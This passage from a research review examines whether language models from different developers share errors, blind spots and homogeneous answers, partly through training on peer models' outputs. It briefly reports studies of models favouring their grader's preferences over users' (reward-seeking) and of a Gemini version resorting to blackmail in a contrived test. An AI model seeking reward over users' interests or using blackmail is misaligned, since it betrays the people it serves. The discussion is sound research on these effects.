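The evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers trained each version on invented documents about its grader's preferences and the conflicting preferences of somebody else, such as its users, then checked whose preferences the model followed. Later versions sided more with the grader. The paper points out that following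 the grader raises a model's score under almost any scoring rule, so two companies could produce the same habit with different graders.

But vigji (2026) ran a version of the test on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it. Reward-seeking may also depend on details that vary between developers, which would make it a poor example of a flaw that everyone's models acquire independently.

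Someone who blames peer training could reply that these runs are less independent than they look. Reinforcement learning can only spread a habit that some of the model's answers already show, and a teacher model may have introduced that habit. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no later training. They traced two of its behaviors, occasional confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the teacher. Using a different teacher for a small set of prompts removed both behaviors, but deleting those prompts did not. The other models in the comparison lacked these behaviors, so in this case the teacher made Gemini less like its competitors. A teacher makes two developers' models alike only if both learn from it, or from teachers with the same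 habits.

To show that common causes are enough to explain the likeness, researchers would have to train two models on the same web text with the same methods, but use peer models as teachers and judges for only one of them. They could then count how many faults each shares with another developer's model. If the counts were about equal, peer training would not be needed to explain the shared faults. This test could still understate the influence of peers, because web text now includes answers copied from chatbots, which both models could learn from during pre-training.

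### Why a worse but different model can be the better choice

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that sharing an algorithm can leave every employer worse off. Raghavan's *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) studies a market that discourages sharing, using a game in which people use AI models to produce content for the same audience. Each player's model produces one item, and each type of item has a value, such as the number of customers who want it. The only player to produce a type gets its full value. If C players produce it, each gets the value divided by C^γ, where γ (gamma) sets how much similarity reduces each player's share. When γ is 1, they split the value equally.

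Suppose there are two players and two types of item, worth 3 and 2, and γ equals 1. Model A always produces the type worth 3, and model B always produces the type worth 2. The table shows what a player earns.

| | Rival uses A | Rival uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player uses A | 1.5 | 3 |
| Player uses B | 2 | 1 |

A player with no competitors should use A, which earns 3, rather than B, which earns 2. But if a rival already uses A, the player does better with B. A benchmark that tests each model alone would rank A first even when B is the better choice.

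Players who share one model can also vary its output by changing the prompt or the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Raghavan assumes that they can't change how the model ranks answers, so a higher-ranked answer is always at least as likely as a lower-ranked one. With the same two types of item, each player ends up choosing the first 80% of the time and earns 1.8 on average. Both would earn 1.9 if they chose it 60% of the time, but then either could gain at the other's expense by choosing it more often. In general, the output becomes more varied with more players or a larger penalty for similarity, but it stays less varied than would be best for everyone. The total value is always at least half of the best possible.

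Raghavan tested the theory with Scattergories, a word game in which players name something that fits a category and starts with a given letter, such as a fish beginning with S. Under the usual rules, only unique answers score, but in most of the experiments players who gave the same answer split the point. Six small open models played 25 rounds of letters and categories, and a seventh model checked whether the answers were valid. Playing alone at the most predictable setting, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%. With more players, most did better using Phi-3.5 than Llama 3.1.

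The figures for single players show roughly how this can happen. At the most predictable temperature setting, a model gives the same answer every time, so two players who both use Llama 3.1 split every point and average 0.46. If one switches to Phi-3.5, that player averages 0.68 if the two models' answers never match, and still scores above 0.46 as long as fewer than about 65% of Phi-3.5's valid answers match Llama's. In the experiment, players could also raise the temperature to get more varied answers. Many of the additional answers from Llama 3.1 were wrong, while Phi-3.5 could give more different right answers. Raghavan suggests that Llama's more extensive post-training may have improved its first choice but made its other answers worse, but did not test this.

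The experiment also gives some direct evidence that models from different developers differ. Raghavan ran each of the six models with 33 combinations of prompt and temperature and compared how they ranked the possible answers. A clustering program correctly grouped all 198 cases by model, even though some prompts asked for answers nobody else would think of. The two models from Meta were the most alike. These were small models from 2024, playing a game with many right answers, so the result may not hold for today's leading models.

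Scattergories also differs from most uses of an assistant in that any valid answer will do. When a question has only one right answer, a model can't differ from a correct rival without being wrong. A model that avoids a blind spot its rivals share is more valuable than they are, but only to users who can tell that it is right. If one assistant catches a dangerous drug interaction that the others overlook, a patient who consults it may see only that it disagrees with them.

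Training contests also differ from Raghavan's market in what they reward. Suppose 60% of users prefer either of two nearly identical chatbots to a third, and 40% prefer the third. In head-to-head votes, the third chatbot loses to each of the others by 60 to 40. If users choose among all three at once, the similar pair get 30% each and the third wins with 40%. Raghavan suggests that league tables with more than two options might rank chatbots differently for this reason. Arena Learning and most preference training compare answers two at a time, so a model gains nothing by serving a minority that its rivals neglect.

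Rivalry would prevent shared blind spots only if customers noticed the faults and developers responded by changing how they train. In Raghavan's model, developers have one reason to do so, because data that competitors lack becomes more valuable when users want something distinctive. Proponents of the opposing view can accept this and still expect the faults to spread. Customers notice an assistant's style immediately but may never notice its errors, so a company could give its assistant a distinctive style while using the same judge as everyone else to check its facts.

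### How correlation can rise while failures fall

Peer training may make models safer even if it makes their errors more correlated. When it removes errors that only one model makes, shared errors become a larger proportion of those that remain.

Suppose every model gets the same 2% of questions wrong, perhaps because the web text about them is wrong. On the other 98%, each model errs 8% of the time, independently of the others. Each model's total error rate is then 2% + 0.98 × 8%, or about 9.8%. Two models are both wrong on 2% + 0.98 × 0.64%, or about 2.6%, of questions. When one model is wrong, the other is therefore also wrong about 27% of the time (2.6% / 9.8%). Now suppose that learning from peers gradually removes the individual errors but not the shared ones.

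| Individual failures on the other 98% | Each model's error rate | Both wrong | Other model wrong when one is | Correlation ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 9.8% | 2.6% | 27% | 0.19 |
| 4% | 5.9% | 2.2% | 36% | 0.32 |
| 1% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 67% | 0.66 |
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 100% | 1 |

In the last row, one model's error predicts the other's perfectly, yet users are better off than in the first row. This holds even for someone who checks every answer with a second model. If the two models always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, that person would miss 263 errors in 10,000 questions in the first row and 200 in the last. The same process could help explain why more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors.

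Peer training could also raise the correlation by spreading faults. If the second model copied all of the first model's answers, both would still be wrong on 9.8% of questions, but always the same ones. The correlation would be 1, as in the last row of the table, but with almost five times as many joint failures. Real training could spread some faults and correct others, depending partly on whether the peer differs enough from the model to correct its individual faults.

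Supporters of the peer-training view also reply that the example takes the 2% as fixed, but every model may fail some of those questions only because every developer used the same teacher or judge. A rise in correlation is therefore consistent with both views. Showing that peer training does harm would require evidence that models fail together on more questions than they would have without it.

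## Do different models make the same mistakes more often than chance predicts?

Different models do make the same mistakes more often than chance predicts, if "chance" means that each model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer. That baseline is easy to exceed, because some questions are hard for every model and some wrong answers are tempting. Much of the excess disappears when researchers adjust for these factors, but they disagree about whether the adjustment removes an irrelevant complication or what they set out to measure.

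### Picking the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues used existing answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Stanford University's HELM covered 71 models, many of them commercial, and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, the team took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched. They left out the questions both got right because two accurate models agree on most questions by being correct.

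HELM questions have three wrong options, so if two models both missed a question and chose among those options at random, they would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, and the average pair there matched 42.3% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face matched more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. Similar training alone is very unlikely to produce such a close match, so some models on the leaderboards may be related in ways that nobody has disclosed.

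The team then used regression to find which pairs matched most often. The last row of the table shows the sum of three regression coefficients.

| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, nothing in common | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

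On HELM, high accuracy raised the match rate about six times as much as coming from the same company did. Two very good models from rival companies therefore had more mistakes in common than two average models from the same company. In a third test, 20 models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and more accurate models again had more similar errors. In that test, the effect of sharing a company was too small to be statistically clear.

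The chance rate of one third applies when the three wrong options are equally likely to be picked. If one wrong option instead draws 70% of each model's errors and the other two draw 15% each, two models that err independently will match on 0.7² + 2 × 0.15², or 53.5%, of the questions they both miss. That would account for about three-quarters of the gap between one third and 60% without any connection between the models.

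### Correcting for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that uses all of a model's answers, right and wrong. They call it chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. A positive score, up to a maximum of 1, means they agree more often, and a negative score means they agree less often.

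Observed agreement accounts for how confident each model is. For each option, Goel and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the two models give it, then add up the results. If one model gives four options 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and another gives them 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, their agreement on that question is 0.42 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.46. The final figure is the average over all questions. Using probabilities avoids treating two models as opposites when one splits two options 51 to 49 and the other splits them 49 to 51.

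Chance agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ÷ (k − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer and k is the number of options. The first term is the chance that both pick the right answer, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong one. If two models are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is 0.097/0.347, or 0.28.

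Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, then calculated each model's average CAPA with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The team excluded pairs from the same developer because one model might be distilled from the other or be a further-trained version of it. This doesn't rule out distillation between companies, so peer training could still contribute to the trend.

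The paper also examines whether question difficulty might explain the trend, and reports that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. But CAPA's chance term treats every question as equally hard and every wrong option as equally tempting.

### Errors in forecasting

In forecasting, a model errs by giving a probability that is too high or too low, not by picking a tempting wrong option. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Between any two models, the errors had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro concludes that the models behave like "a single oracle with noise".

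Some of the questions dated back to 2019, so the models could have read the answers during training. Spiro flagged the 27% of questions on which all three models were right and more than 95% sure. Without them, the average correlation was 0.78, versus 0.77 for the full set, so leaked answers probably don't explain the result, although this filter can't catch questions whose answers only one or two of the models had seen.

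A more serious problem is that every model's error includes the outcome, which is the same for all of them. Suppose 40% of the questions resolve as yes, and two forecasters who know nothing pick their probabilities independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Both tend to be too low when the answer is yes and too high when it is no. The correlation between their errors is the variance of the outcomes divided by the total variance, 0.24/(0.24 + 0.04), or 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't by itself show that models share faults. Spiro compares it with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from research older than Metaculus. A fairer test would compare the models with people forecasting the same questions.

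The direction of the errors is better evidence. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which would be unlikely if their mistakes were independent.

Spiro also tested whether people had picked up the models' biases, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but they also moved towards the truth. After Spiro adjusted for the movement towards the truth, the remaining shift towards the models' predictions was 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.027 to 0.073. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it can't rule out that people are copying models.

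Across five topics, the crowd's average errors from before ChatGPT had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. That would support the view that training on the same text makes models alike, but five topics are too few to be strong evidence.

### Allowing for difficult questions

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards to see how much of the agreement came from the questions. Garg and Raghavan had helped start the debate, Garg by working on the leaderboard study with Kim and Raghavan by proving the hiring theorem with Kleinberg.

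They used item response theory, which comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes its simplest form, the Rasch model. If p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly,

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = θ + β,

where θ is the model's ability and β is how easy the question is.

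Even if two models err independently on each question, their errors look correlated when a test mixes easy and hard questions. For example, two models with an ability of 0.4 each have a 90% chance of answering an easy question (β = 1.8) correctly and a 30% chance on a hard one (β = −1.25). On a test with equal numbers of both, an analyst who adjusted only for the models' accuracy would find a correlation of 0.375 between their errors. Adjusting for question difficulty as well would reduce it to zero.

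Jo and colleagues used a version that also estimates how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option counts as a hard item. They then subtracted the predicted chance of success from each actual result and checked whether these differences, called residuals, were correlated between models.

When Jo and colleagues left question difficulty out of the baseline, the models' residuals were strongly correlated. The correlations shrank substantially after they added it, and some turned slightly negative. A baseline with model ability but no difficulty gave slightly higher correlations than the methods of Kim and Goel, so the switch to item response theory can't explain the drop. This result doesn't directly contradict Goel and colleagues' finding about harder questions. They were checking why similarity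 rises with accuracy, and difficulty could explain much of the overall correlation without explaining that trend.

Attributing shared mistakes to difficulty may hide blind spots, because Jo and colleagues had no separate measure of difficulty and inferred it from how many models failed. If every model had learned the same false date, either from the web or from a common teacher model, the analysis would class the question about that date as hard, and the shared mistake would drop out of the residuals. The method therefore can't distinguish a blind spot that affects every model in the data from a difficult question. Human experts could help by rating the questions, because a question that experts find easy and every model gets wrong is a plausible blind spot. Jo and colleagues note, though, that any human baseline requires deciding which people to use.

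### A baseline that can explain anything

Jo and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any group of models look independent, whatever their pattern of right and wrong answers. Their proof gives each question a hidden type, which sets each model's chance of answering it correctly to either 0 or 1.

Suppose two models are exact copies that fail on the same 10% of questions. In the proof's baseline, those questions form one type, which both models always fail, and the other 90% form a second type, which both always get right. Once an analyst knows a question's type, one model's result adds no information about the other's, so the copies count as independent. For m models, the baseline can need up to 2^m types.

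Analysts can approach this extreme gradually by giving each model several abilities instead of one, such as separate abilities for mathematics and reading. Jo and colleagues fitted baselines with up to 64 abilities and found that the unexplained correlations shrank towards zero on both leaderboards. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions* uses another extension, which places models and questions on a map and lets the distance between them affect the chance of success.

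Finding no excess correlation therefore means little unless the researcher can justify the baseline. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing several baselines on theoretical grounds, repeating the analysis with each and investigating any differences. For peer training, the baseline should account for difficulty that would exist anyway but not for difficulty that a common teacher or judge created, and no published baseline separates the two.

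### How a uniform group can look independent

The choice of models matters as much as the baseline. Suppose a benchmark includes only three copies of one model. All three are right or all three are wrong on every question, so the analysis classes each question as trivial or impossible. Its predictions then match the results and leave no correlation to explain. If a different model is added and correctly answers half of the questions the copies missed, those questions can't be impossible, and it becomes surprising that all three copies failed them.

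Jo and colleagues found this pattern in census data. They trained 57 classifiers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the rest were logistic regressions and small neural networks. The forests seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone, but correlations among them appeared as the researchers added the other classifiers and then 25 artificial ones with random results. Similarly, on HELM, OpenAI's models looked independent until the analysis included other companies' models.

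Another of their theorems shows why it helps to use varied models and questions. When the models or questions are too similar, very different estimates of the models' ability and the questions' difficulty fit the results almost equally well. The theorem limits how far apart those estimates can be, and the limit halves when a measure of variety quadruples.

The low correlations on HELM could therefore mean that the models are independent once difficulty is taken into account, or that they are all so alike that the method can't detect the similarity. Jo and colleagues say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

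The Hugging Face leaderboard has more varied models, and its results were clearer. When Jo and colleagues estimated two abilities for each model, the models formed two clusters that had little to do with overall accuracy or differences between subjects. The clusters more closely matched the models' contributors, families and development pipelines, which the researchers take as evidence of some monoculture. But models in the same family often share pre-training, architecture and teachers, so the clusters can't show which of these makes the models alike.

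### Newer models

The models in the two original leaderboard studies date from 2025 or earlier. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of easier benchmarks, the average correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 across families. On a harder benchmark, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them. Choosing a model from a different company did little to avoid shared errors.

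Hossain and colleagues found much the same when they asked models to pick the better of two answers. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The average was only 0.07 between a leading model and one with freely available weights. If the leading models were just failing the hardest comparisons, the weaker, freely available models should usually have failed them too, and the correlation should have been well above 0.07.

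Mistakes in the answer key could also produce this pattern. Suppose the key marks the worse answer as correct in 4% of comparisons, and two strong models each recognise the better answer 96% of the time, independently. Each model would be marked wrong on 7.7% of comparisons, and the correlation between these apparent errors would be 0.46. For a strong model and a weaker one that is right 75% of the time, the correlation would be 0.15. The strong models seem to share a fault because both are usually marked wrong when the key is wrong. Hossain and colleagues' results from a second dataset, about safety, were less uniform. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still had more errors in common than the open-weight models did, but the Gemini models did not.

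Tieman and Markou found that even the models with the least similar text agreed on wrong answers more often than their baseline predicted. The baseline allows for tempting wrong options. For each question, they used the other 36 of their 38 models to estimate how often two models that were both wrong would give the same answer. But the baseline also uses each model's overall error rate, so some of the excess agreement could come from questions that are hard for all the models. They add that their measure combines two effects, missing the same questions and choosing the same wrong answer, and that future work should separate them.

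Models' answers on multiple-choice tests can also agree because of the letters that label the options. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) studied 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, after overall skill, was a preference for certain letters. The pattern stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the answers among them, but it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in every rotation. This left a marginal excess over chance, which came from two pairs of near-duplicate models and Llama-3.2-1B.

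*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, accounting for each model's preference for certain answer letters when estimating chance agreement. All four models missed six of the questions, often with high confidence. But in one comparison, both models got only 12 questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance predicts by an amount that was not statistically significant. The paper offers flawed questions as one possible explanation for the shared mistakes.

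### Questions that every model fails

Most of these measures compare two models at a time, but a blind spot is most dangerous when no available model can detect it. Chen points out that correlations between pairs can't show how often this happens. The table shows which of three models, A, B and C, fail each of four questions in two imaginary groups.

| Question | Failures in the first group | Failures in the second group |
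|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A and B |
| 2 | B | A and C |
| 3 | C | B and C |
| 4 | A, B and C | none |

In both groups, each model fails half the questions and any two models fail together on exactly one of the four, so the correlation between any two models' failures is 0. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first group and on none in the second. Someone who could always pick the best of the three answers would get 75% right in the first group and 100% in the second.

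Chen counted the problems that every model failed, using up to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Calculations based on correlations between pairs of models had predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. In a smaller test, all 18 models failed the same 5 of 63 programming problems.

The question format also affected how often all the models failed together. Of 130 multiple-choice science questions, none was missed by all 52 models tested. Chen then asked 79 of them without the answer options, and every model missed the same 10. Guessing probably explains much of the difference. If 52 models choose at random among four options, the chance that all of them are wrong is less than one in a million. Multiple-choice leaderboards may therefore hide gaps in knowledge that all the models share.

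These counts are small, and a grading mistake can look like a failure by every model. The best single model scored only 83.6% on the mathematics problems, which seems low for models current in mid-2026. Chen had already replaced an earlier grading program that lowered one model's score by 26 percentage points because it misread long answers. Someone would have to check the answers by hand before treating the 17 failures as a blind spot.

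Decisions about people also look different depending on whether models are compared in pairs or as a whole group. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. It found some support for both the fear that models are so alike that the same people lose out everywhere and the fear that equally accurate models give arbitrarily different decisions. The models were similar, but they rarely all excluded the same person, and changing the prompt made even a single model's predictions more varied. The number of models matters because a person who can try only three has fewer chances of a different decision than one who can try fifty.

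### What the correlations say about peer training

The strongest evidence is that closely related models tend to make the same mistakes. This appears in Kim and colleagues' regression, in the clusters on Hugging Face and in Ali's near-duplicate pairs. There is weaker evidence that models from rival companies share more errors than question difficulty explains. Leading models from different companies do have substantially correlated errors, but no study of them has yet ruled out both hard questions and faulty answer keys as causes.

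None of these studies isolates the effect of training against peers. They compare finished models, and it is impossible to tell from a finished model's errors which teacher, judge or opponent its developer used. Kim and colleagues could include company, architecture and size in their regression because the leaderboards or developers publish them, but they had no such data on the peer models used in training. Spiro mentions overlapping training text, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible causes, but did not test them.

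The closest available evidence is limited. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning is part of post-training, the stage when developers use peer models most, so the result fits the view that peer training spreads shared mistakes. But post-training also changes much else, including how models respond to multiple-choice questions, so the result could have other causes. If developers disclosed which models they used as teachers and judges, researchers could add this information to a regression like Kim's and test whether models with the same judge share more errors than other equally accurate models.

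## Do models from different developers give the same open-ended answers?

Models from different developers tend to offer the same ideas when asked for a metaphor, a slogan or a way to reduce poverty, and people given the same tasks vary more. These requests have hundreds of good answers, so correctness alone doesn't explain the agreement, as it does when two models both name Paris as the capital of France. The strength of this tendency depends heavily on the measure, and the best-known example of it was inaccurate.

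### Metaphors for time

That example comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that users had sent to a chatbot, chose 100 for testing, and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times. To compare two answers, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common.

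When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The average was 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a range of phone cases. Two models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, but both were Alibaba's.

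A two-dimensional plot of all 1,250 answers to the request for a metaphor about time showed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The two dimensions they could show on a flat chart captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the data. On the full data, three clustering methods all found more than two clusters, although their counts ranged from 4 to 52. The team then had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compared time to, both for their own data and for answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares of answers using each metaphor can add up to more than 100%.

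| Time compared to | Schaeffer's 15 models | 43 models from the original study |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

After the correction, there was no second big cluster, but the answers were hardly more varied than first reported, since most used the same metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the rarer metaphors still matter, because a better prompt could bring them out. Many of the rarer metaphors came from answers that listed several options, and five of the 15 models wrote most of those answers. Of the answers that gave only one metaphor, 85.1% used the river.

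Time was also a favourable example, because each model repeated itself more on time than on any of the other eleven topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so they might make that comparison nearly as often as the models do. The team collected a small sample of human answers to check, but suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

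### How similar are two different ideas?

The only baseline Jiang and colleagues gave for their scores was random pairs of answers to different requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. This baseline is weak because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, whoever wrote them.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as a river and a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the team decided that two ideas differed. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61% of pairs exceeded it, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a real effect remains, two to three times what different ideas alone would produce.

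But the 61% comes from repeated answers by the same model, so it is evidence that models repeat themselves and only weak evidence about whether different developers' models agree. The average similarity between models ranges from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is about what two different ideas would score.

Another of Jiang and colleagues' measures does compare models with one another. For each request, they took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 and counted how many different models had written them. The average was about eight. If each model's answers resembled only its own, the count would be one. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that it would be about 22 if similarity didn't depend on which model wrote an answer. The models therefore overlap but remain distinguishable. Without a human comparison, it is hard to say whether eight is high or low.

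### A comparison with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. For the main comparison, they used seven models, each from a different company, so that related models wouldn't inflate the result. The table shows the average distance between two respondents' answers, which is 1 minus their similarity.

| Task | Seven models | People |
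|---|---|---|
| List creative uses for an object, such as a fork | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Write a chain of associations from a starting word | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| List ten words that are as unrelated as possible | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's. They were just much more like one another.

Some of this similarity came from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses for an object, the average distance rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which halved the gap. People also varied more than models on the second and third tests, where all answers are single words.

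Using models from different companies added almost no variety. On a longer version of the first test, the average distance was 0.445 between companies and 0.441 among five of Meta's Llama models.

The comparison is a little unfair because the 102 people had different ages and backgrounds, while every model had the same instruction to be a helpful assistant. When Wenger and Kenett told the models to be as bold and original as possible and promised a $200 reward, the average distance on the first test rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure.

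Schaeffer and colleagues also found that asking for the work of a poet known for startling imagery made answers much more varied by their embedding measures. Among answers they could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and about twice as many answers could not be classified. The gains in variety were also weaker between models than within each one. *IDEAFix* (2026), which tested ways of prompting models for inventive solutions, likewise found that individual ideas became more novel, but different models' ideas stayed similar and leaned strongly towards digital technology.

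### The same ideas in different words

Two answers can get a high similarity score even if a reader would consider them quite different. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated 90 pairs of answers. One pair with a similarity score of 0.852 got only 2 out of 5 for overall similarity. Across all pairs, embedding scores correlated at 0.42 with the ratings for meaning, while a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence reached 0.61. Embedding scores had no significant correlation with the ratings for form, which covers how an answer is written and laid out.

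Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 25 measures, including vocabulary, grammar, length and layout. For each measure, they calculated

N = (D_random − D_between) ÷ (D_random − D_within),

where D_within is the average distance between two answers from one model to the same request, D_between is the distance between answers from two models to the same request, and D_random is the distance between answers picked at random from all models and requests. N is 1 if changing the model makes no difference, and 0 if two models' answers are as far apart as random ones.

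| What the measure compares | D_within | D_between | D_random | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall content (embeddings) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Content, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.81 |
| Shared sequences of words | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.12 |

The models' answers shared much of their content but worded it differently, and each model had its own way of starting and ending an answer. The first score is so high partly because answers to unrelated requests are so far apart, which is the same problem as before. By that measure, two models' answers are still 74% further apart than two answers from one model.

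Whether models are converging also depends on the measure. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average embedding distance between companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the creative-uses test, but only from about 0.34 to 0.32 on real users' requests.

Qiu and colleagues found a similar fall, of 10%, between the 2024 and 2026 releases of five open model families. But the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%, and the difference in how models ended their answers more than doubled. Newer models may therefore give broadly similar answers that differ more in the details. Neither study can show that peer training caused its trend. Patel and colleagues note that distillation, shared data and common training techniques could all link the companies'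 models in ways their analysis would not detect.

### Fewer claims than a web search

For factual topics, web search is another baseline. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 differently worded prompts per topic. They split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

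Their measure of diversity, borrowed from ecology, is the effective number of claims:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. Four equally common claims give a score of 4. If one of the four makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, the score is only 2.6, because the rarer claims add little.

The top 40 Google results scored 3,110 on average, while GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621. The search results were therefore 18.7% more diverse, which Wright and colleagues consider a minimum because of how they sampled the claims. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports that GPT-5 gives 18.7% less varied information, but GPT-5's score is actually 15.7% lower than Google's.

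Newer models gave more varied answers than older ones in every family except Qwen. Letting a model read search results before answering also increased variety, while larger models were less varied than smaller ones. The result for newer models seems to conflict with Qiu and colleagues, who found that newer models repeat themselves more. But Qiu and colleagues repeated identical requests, while Wright and colleagues changed the wording each time, and newer models might respond more to changes in wording.

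The Copenhagen study measures the range of claims each model makes, which is separate from how similar those claims are to other models' claims. Two models could have most of their claims in common, or very few, regardless of how many claims each one makes.

### Does post-training narrow the answers?

Comparing a model before and after post-training gives better evidence about causes than comparing finished models. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) did this for eight open model families in *Narrowing the Horizon*. They asked the models for the best solution to climate change in 64 wordings, 50 times each, and recorded which topics came up. The models gave the most varied answers before post-training.

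Renewable energy gained the most, with odds of appearing about 45 times higher in large post-trained models than in smaller models without post-training. An increase of that size would take a model from mentioning renewables in 20% of answers to 92%. Political and social change, alternative economic systems and nuclear power all became rarer, although leading commercial models mentioned nuclear power much more often than the open models did. In answers about poverty and homelessness, universal basic income and job retraining became more common, while reforms to renting and pensions became less common.

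These shifts are averages across model families, so post-training by different developers tended to favour the same topics. Some of the narrowing may come from length, because the post-trained models wrote shorter answers, with less room for a second idea. Model size also differed in the renewables comparison, and larger models generally gave less varied answers.

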